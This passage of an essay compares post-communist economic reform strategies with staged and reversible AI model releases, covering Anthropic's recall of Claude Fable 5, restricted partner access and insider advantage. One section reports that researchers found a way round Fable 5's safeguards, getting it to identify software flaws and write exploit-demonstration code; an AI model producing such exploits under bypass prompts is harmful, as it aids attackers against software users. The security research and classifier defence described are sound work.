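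Neither case has a control group, so nobody knows how many attacks would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, or how mathematicians would have reacted if the 722 papers had arrived over a year. Researchers could still gather partial evidence. Anthropic could choose by lottery among equally deserving applicants to its $35 million fund, then compare how quickly winners and losers fix their security flaws. OpenAI's model solved most of the big problems in some fields of mathematics and hardly any in others. Over the next few years, someone could compare how many students enter and leave the two groups of fields, much as the Russian study compared company towns.

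## Whether a release can be reversed

Withdrawing a release ends only some of its effects. OpenAI could withdraw three faulty manuscripts a day after publishing them, but it could not give mathematicians back the open problems that the sound manuscripts had solved. If a developer can easily undo a bad release, it can release first and see whether problems arise. A small trial beforehand is worth much more when undoing the release would be difficult or impossible.

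### What a trial is worth

In *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, Dewatripont and Roland (1995) studied this choice for the governments of Eastern Europe. In their model, a government can introduce a package of connected reforms all at once or one after another. It does not know whether the package suits the country, but the first reform gives it some evidence about the rest.

An AI developer faces much the same choice. Suppose a full release has a 60% chance of bringing benefits worth 100 and a 40% chance of doing harm worth 80. Withdrawing it costs 60, which is bad but better than living with the harm. Releasing at once is therefore worth

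0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 60 = 36

The developer could instead run a trial that costs nothing, shows for certain how the full release would turn out, and costs only 10 to stop. The trial delays the full release, and the delay takes a tenth off the value of whatever follows. Starting with a trial is worth

0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 10 = 50

The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Situation | Release at once | Trial first |
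|---|---|---|
| Reversing a full release costs 60 | 36 | 50 |
| Reversing a full release costs 10 | 56 | 50 |
| Reversing costs 60 and the trial teaches nothing | 36 | 32.4 |
| Nobody can reverse a full release | 28 | 50 |

When a full release is as cheap to stop as a trial, the developer loses nothing by experimenting on everyone, and waiting only wastes time. A trial that teaches nothing is worse than useless because it delays the same gamble. In general, a free and fully informative trial beats immediate release by

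(1 − p)(R − r) − p(1 − d)G

where p is the chance of success, G is the gain, R and r are the costs of reversing the full release and the trial, and d is the share of the gain that survives the delay. The first part is what the developer saves by stopping a failure early, and the second is the price of waiting. Here they come to 20 and 6. The trial would still be the better choice if R fell to 26, or if the chance of success rose to 80%.

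The trial doesn't have to be very accurate, either. If it detected only one bad release in four and never raised a false alarm, it would be worth 36.8, slightly more than releasing at once.

Real trials can be painful, though, because connected reforms work badly on their own. The bakery, for example, would struggle if it could set its own bread prices but its flour were still rationed. *Transition*, a set of lecture slides on Dewatripont and Roland's model, calls this harm "interim suffering". In the numerical example, a trial that did more than 14 in damage would not be worth running. The slides also show that the case for gradualism depends on doubt about whether the whole package will work. If a government knows the total gain and is unsure only about who will get it, it has nothing useful to learn about the total, and a big bang does at least as well.

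### Reversals in the transition countries

Post-communist governments reversed reforms quite often. *On the speed of economic reform* (Merlevede and Schoors, 2005) found that 12 of the 25 countries it studied had reversed some reforms. Bulgaria, for example, undid much of its price liberalisation between 1994 and 1997.

They measured reform on an index that starts at 1 for a planned economy and reaches 4.3 for a full market economy. Their equations imply that a country falling from 3.3 to 2 would lose about 17 percentage points of growth that year, compared with one that stayed at 3.3. A country falling from 2.3 to 2 would lose about 2 points. Fast reformers had gone further in the early years, so they would have lost much more growth from a reversal then.

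Merlevede and Schoors then simulated an average country that reformed fully in four years and another that took nine. Without a reversal, the fast country did worse at first but moved ahead after about four years. If both fell back to an index of 2 in the third year, the fast country was still behind at the end of the simulation. A government that cared about total output over the whole period should have chosen gradual reform if it thought the chance of reversal was above 26–31%, depending on the year it expected the reversal. If it cared only about output at the end, the threshold was 41–52%.

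These thresholds look low compared with the 12 countries out of 25, but they depend on strong assumptions. In the equations, a reversal always reduces growth more the further a country has reformed, so the data determine only how much more. Governments also tend to reverse reforms during crises, and the crises would have reduced growth anyway. And the comparison gives both countries the same chance of reversal, although the speed of a reform may well affect whether a later government can undo it.

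### Waiting for bad news

A trial can't reveal a new technology's worst effects if they take years to appear. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might prove harmful. Each sector can keep the old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If there is a disaster, meaning that the new technology proves to have very harmful uses, some sectors that have switched can switch back and others are stuck. Their example of a sector that might be stuck is secondary education, where it may be impossible to remove language models even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

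A sector should switch when its extra output is worth more than the expected loss from being trapped. Suppose the sector produces 100 a year with the old technology and 110 with the new one. After a disaster, the new technology would do 140 of damage a year, 30 more than its output, and this net damage would grow by 2% a year. At a discount rate of 5%, the loss from being trapped is 2,000 in forgone output from the old technology plus 1,000 in net damage.

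If there is a 1% chance of disaster this year and a 50% chance of being trapped by it, the expected loss is 15. That is more than the 10 of extra output, so the sector should wait. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one. Once the estimate falls to 0.5% a year, the expected loss is 7.5 and the sector should switch. The best path for the whole economy therefore starts slowly, with the least dangerous sectors, and typically speeds up as people become more confident.

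Faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. If the net damage in the example grew by 4% a year, being trapped would mean a loss of 5,000, and at a 0.5% chance of disaster the expected loss would be 12.5, so the sector should keep waiting. Fast growth also makes the loss from a short delay small compared with the large benefits that come later. This conclusion depends on the damage being large and growing in step with the technology's abilities, which is plausible for cyberattacks or disinformation but less so for a tool that only wastes students' time.

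Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They call this mostly a simplification, but it matters a great deal for withholding. If people learn about the danger just as time passes, society can delay using the technology without learning any less. If they learn mainly from use, as OpenAI argues in its case for iterative deployment, a capability that nobody outside the company can use may look safe for years without anyone having tested it. In that case, the model supports early use in places that can easily stop, rather than a long period of secrecy.

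In the model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this with a different tax for each sector. If it cannot tax sectors separately, it may do better to ban the technology in the most dangerous ones until the risk falls. The economist Joshua Gans has argued in response to similar problems that tools applied after the fact, especially legal liability, often work better than restrictions in advance. Liability lets people try things that turn out to be harmless. But a court can only award money, so liability works less well when the harm is permanent or exceeds what the company can pay.

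### Reformers who wanted no way back

Russia's reformers saw reversal as the main danger rather than a safeguard, since the people most likely to reverse their reforms were opponents who would do so even if the reforms were working. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Privatizing Russia*, argued that privatisation had to be fast because a slow programme would bring people too few benefits to win their support. Privatisation would also make the reforms harder to reverse, because the government could then abolish the ministries that had run the firms, and the new owners would resist interference that raised their taxes or cut their profits.

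In a comment on the paper, Sachs wrote that he and its authors had advised "speed above perfection" in distributing shares. The aim was to "make facts" by establishing private property widely, even if insiders got a large part of it. According to Boycko and colleagues' later book of the same name, 40 million Russians owned shares by the end of the voucher programme. To take back the firms, a government would have had to take shares from all of them.

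The vouchers' price gives some idea of how likely a reversal seemed. It collapsed when Gaidar lost his post in December 1992 and doubled soon after Yeltsin won a referendum in April 1993. After Yeltsin dissolved parliament that autumn, it more than doubled again, to 27,000 roubles in early November. High inflation accounts for part of the rise, but the timing suggests traders were watching politics closely.

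The worked example shows when such a strategy makes sense. With a reversal cost of 10, immediate release was worth 56, assuming that whoever was in charge would reverse only a failure. If there is also a one-in-two chance that a successor would cancel a success, the value falls to 23. Raising the reversal cost to 60 would increase the value to 36, provided that the higher cost deterred the successor. In this example, deliberately making the release harder to reverse is worthwhile if the chance of a successor cancelling a success is above about 30%.

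Russia's reformers could reasonably have put the chance higher than that in 1992. But they also made their mistakes hard to undo, including the transfer of firms to managers who stripped their assets. The protection against reversal was incomplete. Most firms stayed private, but in the 2000s the state took back control of much of the energy industry, where it had the most to gain.

Other governments have tried to deter reversal by making it more damaging, with mixed results. *International Organizations and Structural Reforms* (Galiani, Torre and Torrens, 2015) compares Argentina and Greece. Argentine reformers considered replacing the peso with the dollar so that the country could not easily abandon its fixed exchange rate. It devalued in 2002 anyway, after a severe crisis, and slowly began to undo its other reforms. Joining the euro made reversal more damaging for Greece, which by 2015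 had not reversed its reforms despite years of recession. Galiani and colleagues call this method risky. If the reversal still happens, everyone suffers the greater damage, including people who never wanted the reform.

*The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies* describes both big bang reformers and gradualists as trying to make reform irreversible. Big bang reformers move quickly to limit what a successor can undo, while gradualists use each step to create supporters for the next. In Dewatripont and Roland's model, gradualism can also encourage investment, because investors who fear that a whole package will fail have less reason to wait when the reform comes in steps. If they build factories after the first step, a later government will find it harder to reverse the reform.

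China kept the ability to reverse its reforms and used it. After the panic over the 1988 price reform, the government restricted credit, cut investment and restored many price controls. Growth fell to about 4% in 1989 and 1990, less than half its usual rate, while inflation fell to about 3%. The retrenchment lasted until 1991. Early in 1992 Deng Xiaoping toured southern China to press for faster reform, and the government began freeing prices again.

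China could retreat from reform relatively easily because planners still had their offices, quotas and staff. The government could also reverse some reforms without reversing them all, and it left household farming in place. But the leaders who preferred central planning could have used the same offices to restore it for good. Reform resumed partly because Deng Xiaoping, at 87, was still healthy and powerful enough to insist on it, and nobody should design a policy that depends on one person's health and influence.

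### The recall of Claude Fable 5

The clearest test of whether an AI release can be reversed came in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model three days after its release. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's account.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
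| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic suspends both for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government used export controls, which restrict what foreigners can obtain. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too.

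The recall was technically easy because Fable 5 is a hosted model, meaning it runs on computers Anthropic controls and users send it requests over the internet. Anthropic could stop answering those requests the same day, without having to find or collect anything.

The suspension was more disruptive for businesses. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that a business might be using the model without knowing it, through a sales platform or coding tool that automatically adopted the latest version. Switching to another model could mean checking output again and reviewing promises to customers. Still, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8 remained available, and hardly any business can have reorganised around Fable 5 in three days. The same order a year later would have been far more disruptive.

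The recall probably prevented little harm, because competitors' models had the same capability. Anthropic found in tests that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with access to those models could repeat the tests.

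During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. The company says the classifier blocks the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so users got back a slightly less useful model.

This repair is also a reversal, but a much smaller one. A company that hosts its model can remove one function and leave the rest running. If the Amazon technique was as minor as Anthropic says, doing that from the start would have avoided the shutdown. Anthropic has since proposed rating such bypasses by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much skill an attacker needs to use them, and how easily other people could find them. The Amazon technique would have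 scored low on at least the first of these. An agreed scale like this would help a government choose between a patch and a recall.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted that governments may need power to block dangerous models but called this use of it arbitrary. The government had no agreed threshold or formal testing process, and it acted after customers had started using the model. Its long dispute with Anthropic also made its motives hard to judge. Axios had quoted an official who said the model should stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks, which at least gave the delay a specific purpose. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement as a "fragile truce".

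The order did not stop Anthropic from developing models. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that the order may have slowed internal use, presumably because it covered foreign staff, but not development. A recall can therefore widen the gap between insiders and the public, as withholding does.

### Limiting GPT-5.6 in advance

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in late June, while the Fable 5 order was still in force. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked OpenAI to start with vetted partners. As a result, the public lost nothing it already had, and no business had to replace a tool suddenly.

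In the terms of the worked example, GPT-5.6 got a trial and Fable 5 got a full release followed by a reversal. The trial was the less disruptive way to be cautious, but its value depended on what the government could learn from it. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that officials had until August to create standard tests for the security risks of new models. So in June they were approving customers before they had agreed on what counted as a safe result. The government can easily learn nothing from a trial like that, although OpenAI could still learn from its partners' experience.

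The limits did not last long. By the middle of July, a version called GPT-5.6 Sol was competing with Fable 5 for ordinary subscribers. This competition also made it harder for Anthropic to withdraw its own model, even though a hosted model may be easy to switch off. The company had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for it by use, because it was short of computing power. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had made the plan "untenable", since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model. From 20 July, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its more expensive plans.

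### Published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own computers, copy it and retrain it to ignore its safeguards. If a serious flaw appears, the developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one will keep it.

This corresponds to the last line of the table, where immediate release is worth 28 and a trial is worth 50. A developer that intends to publish weights can run the trial by hosting the model first. It would learn how people misuse the model while it could still stop them. Hosting would not reveal some dangers, especially those that appear only after someone retrains the model, so outside testers would need to try retraining it separately.

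The June recall shows how published weights can limit a government's options. Axios reported that Chinese companies were releasing open-weight models that rivalled Opus 4.8, one of the models that had matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. An American order that removed Fable 5 from the market could not remove those models too.

Some people favour releasing a model's weights because they can't be recalled. A business running an open-weight model on its own machines would have noticed nothing on 12 June. Someone who expects companies or governments to take away useful AI for bad reasons might want to publish weights, much as Russia's reformers handed out vouchers to make privatisation hard to reverse. The argument is strongest for models whose worst uses would do little harm. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, the risk that nobody can withdraw it matters much more than the risk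 that a government will withdraw it wrongly.

The release of a hosted model is also harder to reverse than it looks, because any stolen copies and the models rivals have distilled from it remain after the developer switches off the original.

### What a recall leaves behind

Switching off a model stops people from asking it new questions but leaves them with the answers they already have. An attacker who used Fable 5 to find a flaw on 10 June still knew about it on 13 June. The only remedy is to repair the software, which Project Glasswing showed can take much longer than finding the flaw. People also keep useful knowledge, such as OpenAI's proofs.

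Job losses are slower to appear and harder to reverse. Suppose an insurance company replaces 80 of its 100 claims handlers with an AI, and a year later the developer withdraws it. The company cannot get all 80 people back, because some have moved, retired or found other work. The 20 who stayed cannot do everyone's job while they train replacements. For a time the company has no AI and too few staff, so its customers wait for their money. The former handlers gain little from the withdrawal unless the company rehires them at close to their old pay.

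People can also become dependent without anyone losing a job. A school that has rewritten its courses around an AI tutor can cancel the subscription, but it would then have to rewrite the courses again, and its newest teachers might never have taught without the tutor. This is why Acemoglu and Lensman chose education as an example of a change that may be impossible to undo.

The loss from reversing a release usually grows with time, so a public test that is safe for a week may not be safe for a year. In the worked example, immediate release is better than a trial as long as the loss from reversing it is less than 25. If that loss starts at 10 and rises by 5 a month as users come to depend on the model, the developer has three months to discover a failure. Amazon's researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards in a few days, but damage to children's education or to the supply of trained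 claims handlers could take years to show up. By then, a recall might do more harm than good.

Developers and their customers can slow this rise in cost. Anthropic had kept Opus 4.8 running, so its users could fall back on it. A developer could promise to keep each old model available for a fixed period after releasing a new one. The insurance company could keep 40 handlers instead of 20 for the first year. It would save less money, but it could still pay its customers' claims if the AI failed.

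## Who profits while access is partial

A security company with early access to a restricted AI model can sell better products than a rival that has to wait. Critics of gradual reform thought such advantages could do more harm than sudden change. In a half-open system, people with the right connections can buy on the closed side and sell on the open side. They make money as long as the gap lasts, so they have a reason to stop the government from finishing the reform.

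### Why connected reforms had to come together

Lipton and Sachs (1990), in *Creating a Market Economy in Eastern Europe*, argued for speed while advising Poland's Solidarity movement. They called the transition a "seamless web". Firms respond sensibly to prices only if prices reflect scarcity, which they cannot do while people have far more money to spend than there are goods to buy. A government can end the excess demand by restricting credit, but some firms will then fail, and without realistic prices nobody can tell which ones should.

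Partial reform had also created a new way to profit from shortages. Lipton and Sachs measured excess demand as

ex = (Y − PS)/Y

where Y is what people want to spend, P is the official price and S is the supply. Suppose shoppers have 150 to spend on 100 pairs of shoes with an official price of 1. Excess demand is then a third, and the black-market price is 1.5. If anyone can queue for shoes and resell them, people keep joining the queue until the time they lose is worth the whole 0.5 they could make on a pair. Nobody gets rich, and the shoppers and dealers together waste time worth 50.

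The factory's manager doesn't have to queue, though. In Poland and Hungary, where the communist governments had allowed some private business, managers opened their own firms, sold them scarce goods at the official price, and resold the goods at the black-market price. Doing this with 20 pairs of shoes would bring a manager a profit of 10. But independent private firms often had to pay bribes or black-market prices for their materials.

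Raising the official price to 1.5 would end both the queue and the manager's profit, which is why Lipton and Sachs wanted to free prices quickly. But they expected privatisation to take many years, with controls on state firms' wages and investment in the meantime, so even their programme left some of the system closed for a long time.

### How freed buyers can take inputs from better uses

Partial reform can also reduce output. *The Transition to a Market Economy* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1992) models an economy in which producers may sell to private firms at any price but must still sell to state firms at the state price. Private firms can then draw inputs away from state firms that would have made better use of them.

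Suppose sawmills produce 100 loads of timber a month, and a state railway works and a group of private builders both want it. For either buyer, the value of the qth load is

5 − q/20

so the first is worth nearly 5 and the fiftieth is worth 2.5. Planners originally give each buyer 50 loads at a price of 1. The government then lets the sawmills choose their customers, but still forbids the railway works to pay more than 1.

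The builders only have to offer slightly more than 1 to get all the timber they want. They buy 80 loads, the last of which is worth only about 1 to them. The railway works gets the remaining 20 and would pay 4 for another.

| Arrangement | Railway works | Builders | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 50 loads | 50 loads | 375 |
| Sawmills choose, state price fixed at 1 | 20 loads | 80 loads | 330 |
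| Sawmills must deliver the railway's quota first | 50 loads | 50 loads | 375 |
| All prices free | 50 loads | 50 loads | 375 |

The government can avoid the loss by reversing the reform, enforcing the quota, or freeing the remaining controlled price. China mostly enforced its quotas in the early years of reform, but the Soviet Union did not after 1988. Murphy and colleagues argue that this is why partial reform worked better in China.

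The example assumes that the railway works uses timber as well as the builders do. If it made only half as much from each load, the diversion would increase the total from 281 to 285. Many Soviet-style factories were wasteful enough for this to matter. So partial reform can do harm in the way the model describes, but in any real case someone still has to find out whether the buyers who lose their supplies were using them well.

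### Hellman's early winners

Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, argued that the main obstruction to reform came from people who had already gained from it. Managers stripped assets from the firms they had acquired, bankers opposed measures against inflation, and local officials kept competitors out of their regions. Many economists had expected the losers to obstruct reform, because unemployment and high prices would come before the benefits.

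These people wanted some reform, but not all of it. For example, a manager might buy oil at a controlled price of 20 a tonne and export it for 100. That manager would support free trade, which makes the exports possible, but oppose a free domestic price, which would end the profit. Hellman called the result a "partial reform equilibrium", in which a few people collect large gains and everyone else bears the cost.

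Hellman measured how partial a country's reforms were by calculating the variance of nine ratings from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, each from 1 to 4. The ratings covered matters such as prices, trade, banking, competition and law. Variance measures how widely the ratings differ, so a country that scores 1 on everything has a variance of 0, as does one that scores 4 on everything. A country with five 4s and four 1s has a variance of about 2.2.

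Hellman found the most uneven ratings among countries that had reformed moderately. Those countries also had the largest increases in inequality and the deepest recessions. The table shows the average for each group, excluding countries affected by war. The Gini coefficient is a standard measure of income inequality.

| Extent of reform | Rise in Gini coefficient, 1987–88 to 1993–94 | Fall in GDP, 1989 to 1994 |
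|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 18% | 19% |
| Upper middle | 43% | 35% |
| Lower middle | 53% | 43% |
| Slow | 30% | 28% |

In Russia, the share of income going to the richest fifth of the population rose by 20 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.8 points among the advanced reformers.

Hellman's groups are weaker evidence against gradualism than they look, because they reflect how far each country had reformed by the mid-1990s, not how quickly it had tried to reform. Hungary was among the advanced reformers, yet Hellman describes its strategy as explicitly gradual. Russia had a big bang and mass privatisation but was still among the partial reformers. Hellman also accepts that every strategy leaves gaps for a time, since a government can free prices much faster than it can build a competent bank.

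The middle groups also contained many former Soviet republics, whose difficult starting conditions could explain some of their losses. Hellman does not claim that partial reform caused the inequality. He could not measure the winners' power directly, so he used political rights and the size of governing coalitions as substitutes, reasoning that winners have less control where more people have a say. Both were strongly correlated with progress in reform (0.78 and 0.72), but there could be many other reasons for this.

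Slantchev's *The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions* (2005) tested Hellman's account against the older one in 25 post-communist countries, using inflation and economic growth to judge how well reform was going. Democracies did at least as well as other governments even when unemployment was high, which suggests that the losers were not the problem but does not prove that the winners were. Slantchev reads Hellman's theory as predicting that long-lived governments will reform less, because they are more likely to be beholden to the winners. Instead, a government's stability made no difference in democracies and helped reform slightly elsewhere. Slantchev thought it might be impossible to measure the winners' influence systematically, because so much of it runs through personal contacts.

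Reform can also stall for a different reason. *Perils of Polarization* attributes this to a long struggle between ex-communists and anti-communists, in which each side could block the other's programme but not carry out its own. The resulting policy was incoherent, but neither side had designed it to enrich anyone.

### Reselling China's quota goods

Under China's two-track system, the same tonne of steel had two prices, and the gap between them shows directly how much insiders could make. *Measuring Corruption under China's Dual-Track System* (Li, 2003) describes how officials bought goods at the planned price and sold them at the market price through "briefcase companies", so called because their only physical assets were items such as business cards and company seals.

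In Li's example, the planning office buys steel at 1,000 yuan a tonne. It sells some to two briefcase companies at 1,050, an approved 5% markup. The companies resell it among themselves, adding about 5% each time, until the price reaches the market level of 1,340. Every sale looks legal, and the planning office's accounts balance. In one reported case, a shipment of steel plate changed hands on paper 129 times, and its price rose from 1,750 yuan a tonne to 4,600.

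An auditor could detect the fraud only by comparing what producers had delivered to the plan with what users had received from it. Li made this comparison using survey data from state manufacturers. About 12% of planned output was missing in 1985, and about a third between 1987 and 1989. The profits from the fraud were nearly 10% of GDP, when even a high-ranking official seldom earned 10,000 yuan a year. A second method, based on tracing goods to their final users, gave smaller estimates, as Li expected, but they still showed diversion from 1986 onwards.

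These figures make the two-track system look less protective than it does in theory. The officials also had a reason to keep the plan going, and between 1985 and 1989 they required the average firm in Li's survey to sell more to the plan while giving it less in return. *Corruption and Resource Allocation Under China's Dual Track System*, which uses data from 769 state firms, adds that such corruption was among the suspected reasons reform had lost public support by 1989.

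Yet the officials who profited did not stop further reform. China freed most of its remaining prices in the early 1990s, and this form of diversion disappeared along with planning. Corruption continued in finance, where the government still controlled who could borrow. In *The Lessons of China's Transition to a Market Economy*, Lin, Cai and Li cite China's exceptional growth as evidence against the view that partial reform defeats itself, but they also note China's worsening cycle of boom and bust. China's experience shows that enormous insider gains are compatible with both growth and further reform, though the country might have grown faster without them.

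### Local governments and their factories

Alwyn Young argued in *The Razor's Edge* (2000) that China's partial reforms had created new restrictions as well as new profits. Planners had set prices so that industry made most of the money. When they loosened their control, local governments built factories to get a share of it. Competition between these factories cut into the profits, so local governments that had gained from the first reform undid part of it by keeping out goods from other provinces.

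VoxChina's *The Impact of Intranational Trade Barriers on Exports* repeats some of Young's examples, including local purchasing quotas and fines for selling goods from elsewhere. But examples alone cannot show that barriers were rising across the country. In *No Razor's Edge*, Holz (2009) found a problem with each of Young's five arguments for a general increase. In Holz's comparison with the United States, China looked like a normal, fairly integrated large economy.

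VoxChina's own study of a later tax reform found that an increase in local protectionism reduced both trade between provinces and manufacturing exports. So local governments did sometimes protect their own firms, but whether gradual reform made China as a whole more fragmented is still in doubt.

### Russia's loans for shares

Fast reform also made insiders rich. *Corporate Governance and Restructuring* (2001), a World Bank conference paper, describes the asset stripping that followed mass privatisation in Russia and the Czech Republic. Russia's most notorious privatisation sales came a year after its voucher programme ended.

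In late 1995 the Russian government was short of money. It borrowed from a handful of banks and gave them shares in a dozen large companies as security, with auctions to decide who would make each loan. The banks often ran the auctions in which they or their allies were bidding. Oneximbank organised the auction for 38% of Norilsk Nickel, a giant metals producer, and won with an offer of $170.1 million, $100,000 above the minimum. The organisers rejected a rival bid of $355 million, saying it lacked an adequate guarantee.

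The government had until September 1996 to repay the loans. When it did not, the lenders could sell the shares, and they generally sold them to companies connected to themselves. Because the deadline fell after the presidential election, the bankers had a strong reason to help Yeltsin win.

Even if some of the new owners ran their companies better than the old managers had, as defenders of the scheme say, that did not justify turning away a bidder who offered twice as much. The bankers profited because they controlled who could take part, much as Chinese officials profited from controlling who could buy cheap steel. Although one country had moved fast and the other slowly, in both the money went to whoever controlled access. Moving fast therefore gives little protection unless access is also broad.

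### Who gains from restricted AI access

Anthropic controls an opening of this kind when it decides who may use its restricted models. In June 2026 it added partners to Project Glasswing from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Partners also had to meet its security requirements.

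This is a sensible way to choose if the aim is to protect the public, but it favours organisations that are already large. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By June it had about 200 partners, at most 0.1% of that number.

Anthropic's credits kept early access cheap for its partners, at least at first. The partners' main documented benefit was a head start in fixing their own software, but some can also make money from their access. In August, Anthropic said it was working with security companies to build Claude Mythos 5 into the products they sell. Other companies could register their interest, but they have to compete without the model until Anthropic accepts them.

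Nobody has published figures for what this advantage is worth, so these numbers are invented. Suppose customers would pay an extra $100 million a year for security products that run on the restricted model. If only four vendors have the model, each can earn up to $25 million of that. If every vendor has it, competition returns most of the money to customers, or about $10,000 each if there are 10,000 of them. Hellman's argument therefore applies to software too, because each of the four vendors has far more reason to hire a lobbyist than any customer does.

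The claim that approved vendors would lobby to keep others out is conjecture. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction in 2026, widening access in June and again in August. The vendors are also in a weaker position than Russia's bankers were, because they do not control the model and competitors may soon have something similar. An approved vendor cannot stop a rival laboratory from releasing its model, but it could ask the government to require a licence for such models, citing safety. When officials approve each customer, as they did at first for GPT-5.6, companies also know whom to lobby.

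The developer has a bigger advantage than any partner. Its staff get the model first, pay only what it costs to run, and can use it to build the next one. Some laws may encourage a company to keep that advantage. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists rules that apply when a company releases a model but not when it only uses the model internally. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a transparency report before they release a frontier model. Such rules may be worthwhile, but they make release more burdensome, and a company can put off that burden by keeping the model internal.

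Anthropic tries to block the use of its public models for advanced AI research, which may also help it keep its lead. The restriction is documented, but the motive is harder to establish, because a company worried about a dangerous race would impose the same restriction as one protecting its lead.

### Limiting the insiders' advantage

A developer can reduce favouritism by publishing its criteria for access, so that rejected companies can see why and object. The criterion "could be catastrophic" is a start, but applicants cannot easily tell whether they meet it. A clearer rule might admit any organisation that maintains software used by a given number of hospitals. It might also admit any security vendor that passes a given inspection, since a small vendor may have no critical software of its own.

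Even with good criteria for granting access, someone needs to check how people use it. China's quotas were official entitlements, and a third of the goods still went missing. Li discovered this by comparing accounts from both ends. An outside auditor could do something similar with AI by comparing partners' stated plans for a model with their actual use of it, as recorded in the developer's logs.

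An expiry date would prevent a temporary advantage from becoming permanent through neglect, but its effect depends on what happens if nobody acts in time. Under Russia's loans for shares scheme, the bankers got the companies when the government did not repay the loans by the deadline. For restricted AI, the default should instead hurt the insiders. For instance, a vendor's exclusive right to build products on a model could lapse after six months, and the developer would then have to supply either every vendor that met the same security standard or none. Anyone who wanted an extension would have to ask for it publicly.

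An expiry date can safely end a partner's privilege, but opening a dangerous model to everyone just because a date had arrived would be reckless, since the date does not make the model safe. In June Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level cybersecurity abilities.

The most promising remedy is to give people a model's output without giving them direct access to it. Since 21 August, business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their own code. They get a list of flaws, each with severity and confidence ratings and a suggested fix, but they cannot give the model other instructions. A person has to approve every patch. The scans cost the same as ordinary use.

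In the invented example, this would reduce the four vendors' $100 million, because customers could buy much of the service directly. It also carries less risk than open access, provided customers scan only their own code, since an attacker could use a list of flaws in someone else's program.

Selling outputs works best for narrow tasks with a clear result. A scientist exploring an unfamiliar problem needs to ask the model a series of questions, and a fixed report is a poor substitute. Selling outputs also leaves the developer in control of how access widens. If Anthropic sold the scans and also decided which security companies could use Mythos 5, it would be choosing its own competitors. An independent body could make that choice instead, or the developer could promise to supply rival vendors on the same terms as its own product.

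## Political backlash

Hellman's early winners resist further reform because they profit from the half-finished one. Ordinary voters may resist reform because they expect to lose from it, even when most of them would gain. If smaller steps weakened this resistance, that would be a reason to prefer them to a single large change.

### Why a majority can reject a change that would help it

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that rational, risk-neutral voters can reject a reform that would benefit most of them if they don't know in advance who will gain.

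Suppose 100 people vote on opening their country to foreign trade. Forty already work in export industries and would gain $200 each. The other 60 work in industries that would have to compete with imports. Twenty of them would find better jobs and also gain $200 each, but 40 would lose $200 each. The country would gain $4,000 overall, and 60 of the 100 voters would be better off.

But the 60 don't know which of them will find better jobs. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining and a two-in-three chance of losing, so on average each expects

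(1/3) × 200 − (2/3) × 200 = −67

and all 60 vote no. The table compares this with Fernandez and Rodrik's opposite case, in which everyone votes for a reform that most of them will regret.

| | Most would gain | Most would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Already in favoured jobs | 40 people | 10 people |
| Others who turn out to gain | 20 people | 20 people |
| Losers | 40 people | 70 people |
| Gain per winner | $200 | $300 |
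| Loss per loser | $200 | $67 |
| What people outside the favoured jobs expect | −$67 | +$15 |
| Vote before the reform | 60–40 against | 100–0 in favour |
| Vote if everyone knew their own result | 60–40 in favour | 70–30 against |

Voters are more likely to repeal an unpopular reform they passed by mistake than to pass a popular one they rejected by mistake. Once the unpopular reform has passed, 70 people know that they have lost, and they can repeal it. When voters reject the popular reform, nobody finds out who would have gained, so the same 60 people have the same reason to reject it next time.

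In the full model, workers pay for retraining before they learn how well the new work suits them. That is realistic, since a translator can't know whether she would make a good nurse until she has trained for a while. Fernandez and Rodrik also thought their argument explained why firms in Taiwan and South Korea in the 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s opposed opening to trade, then defended it strongly once authoritarian governments had imposed it.

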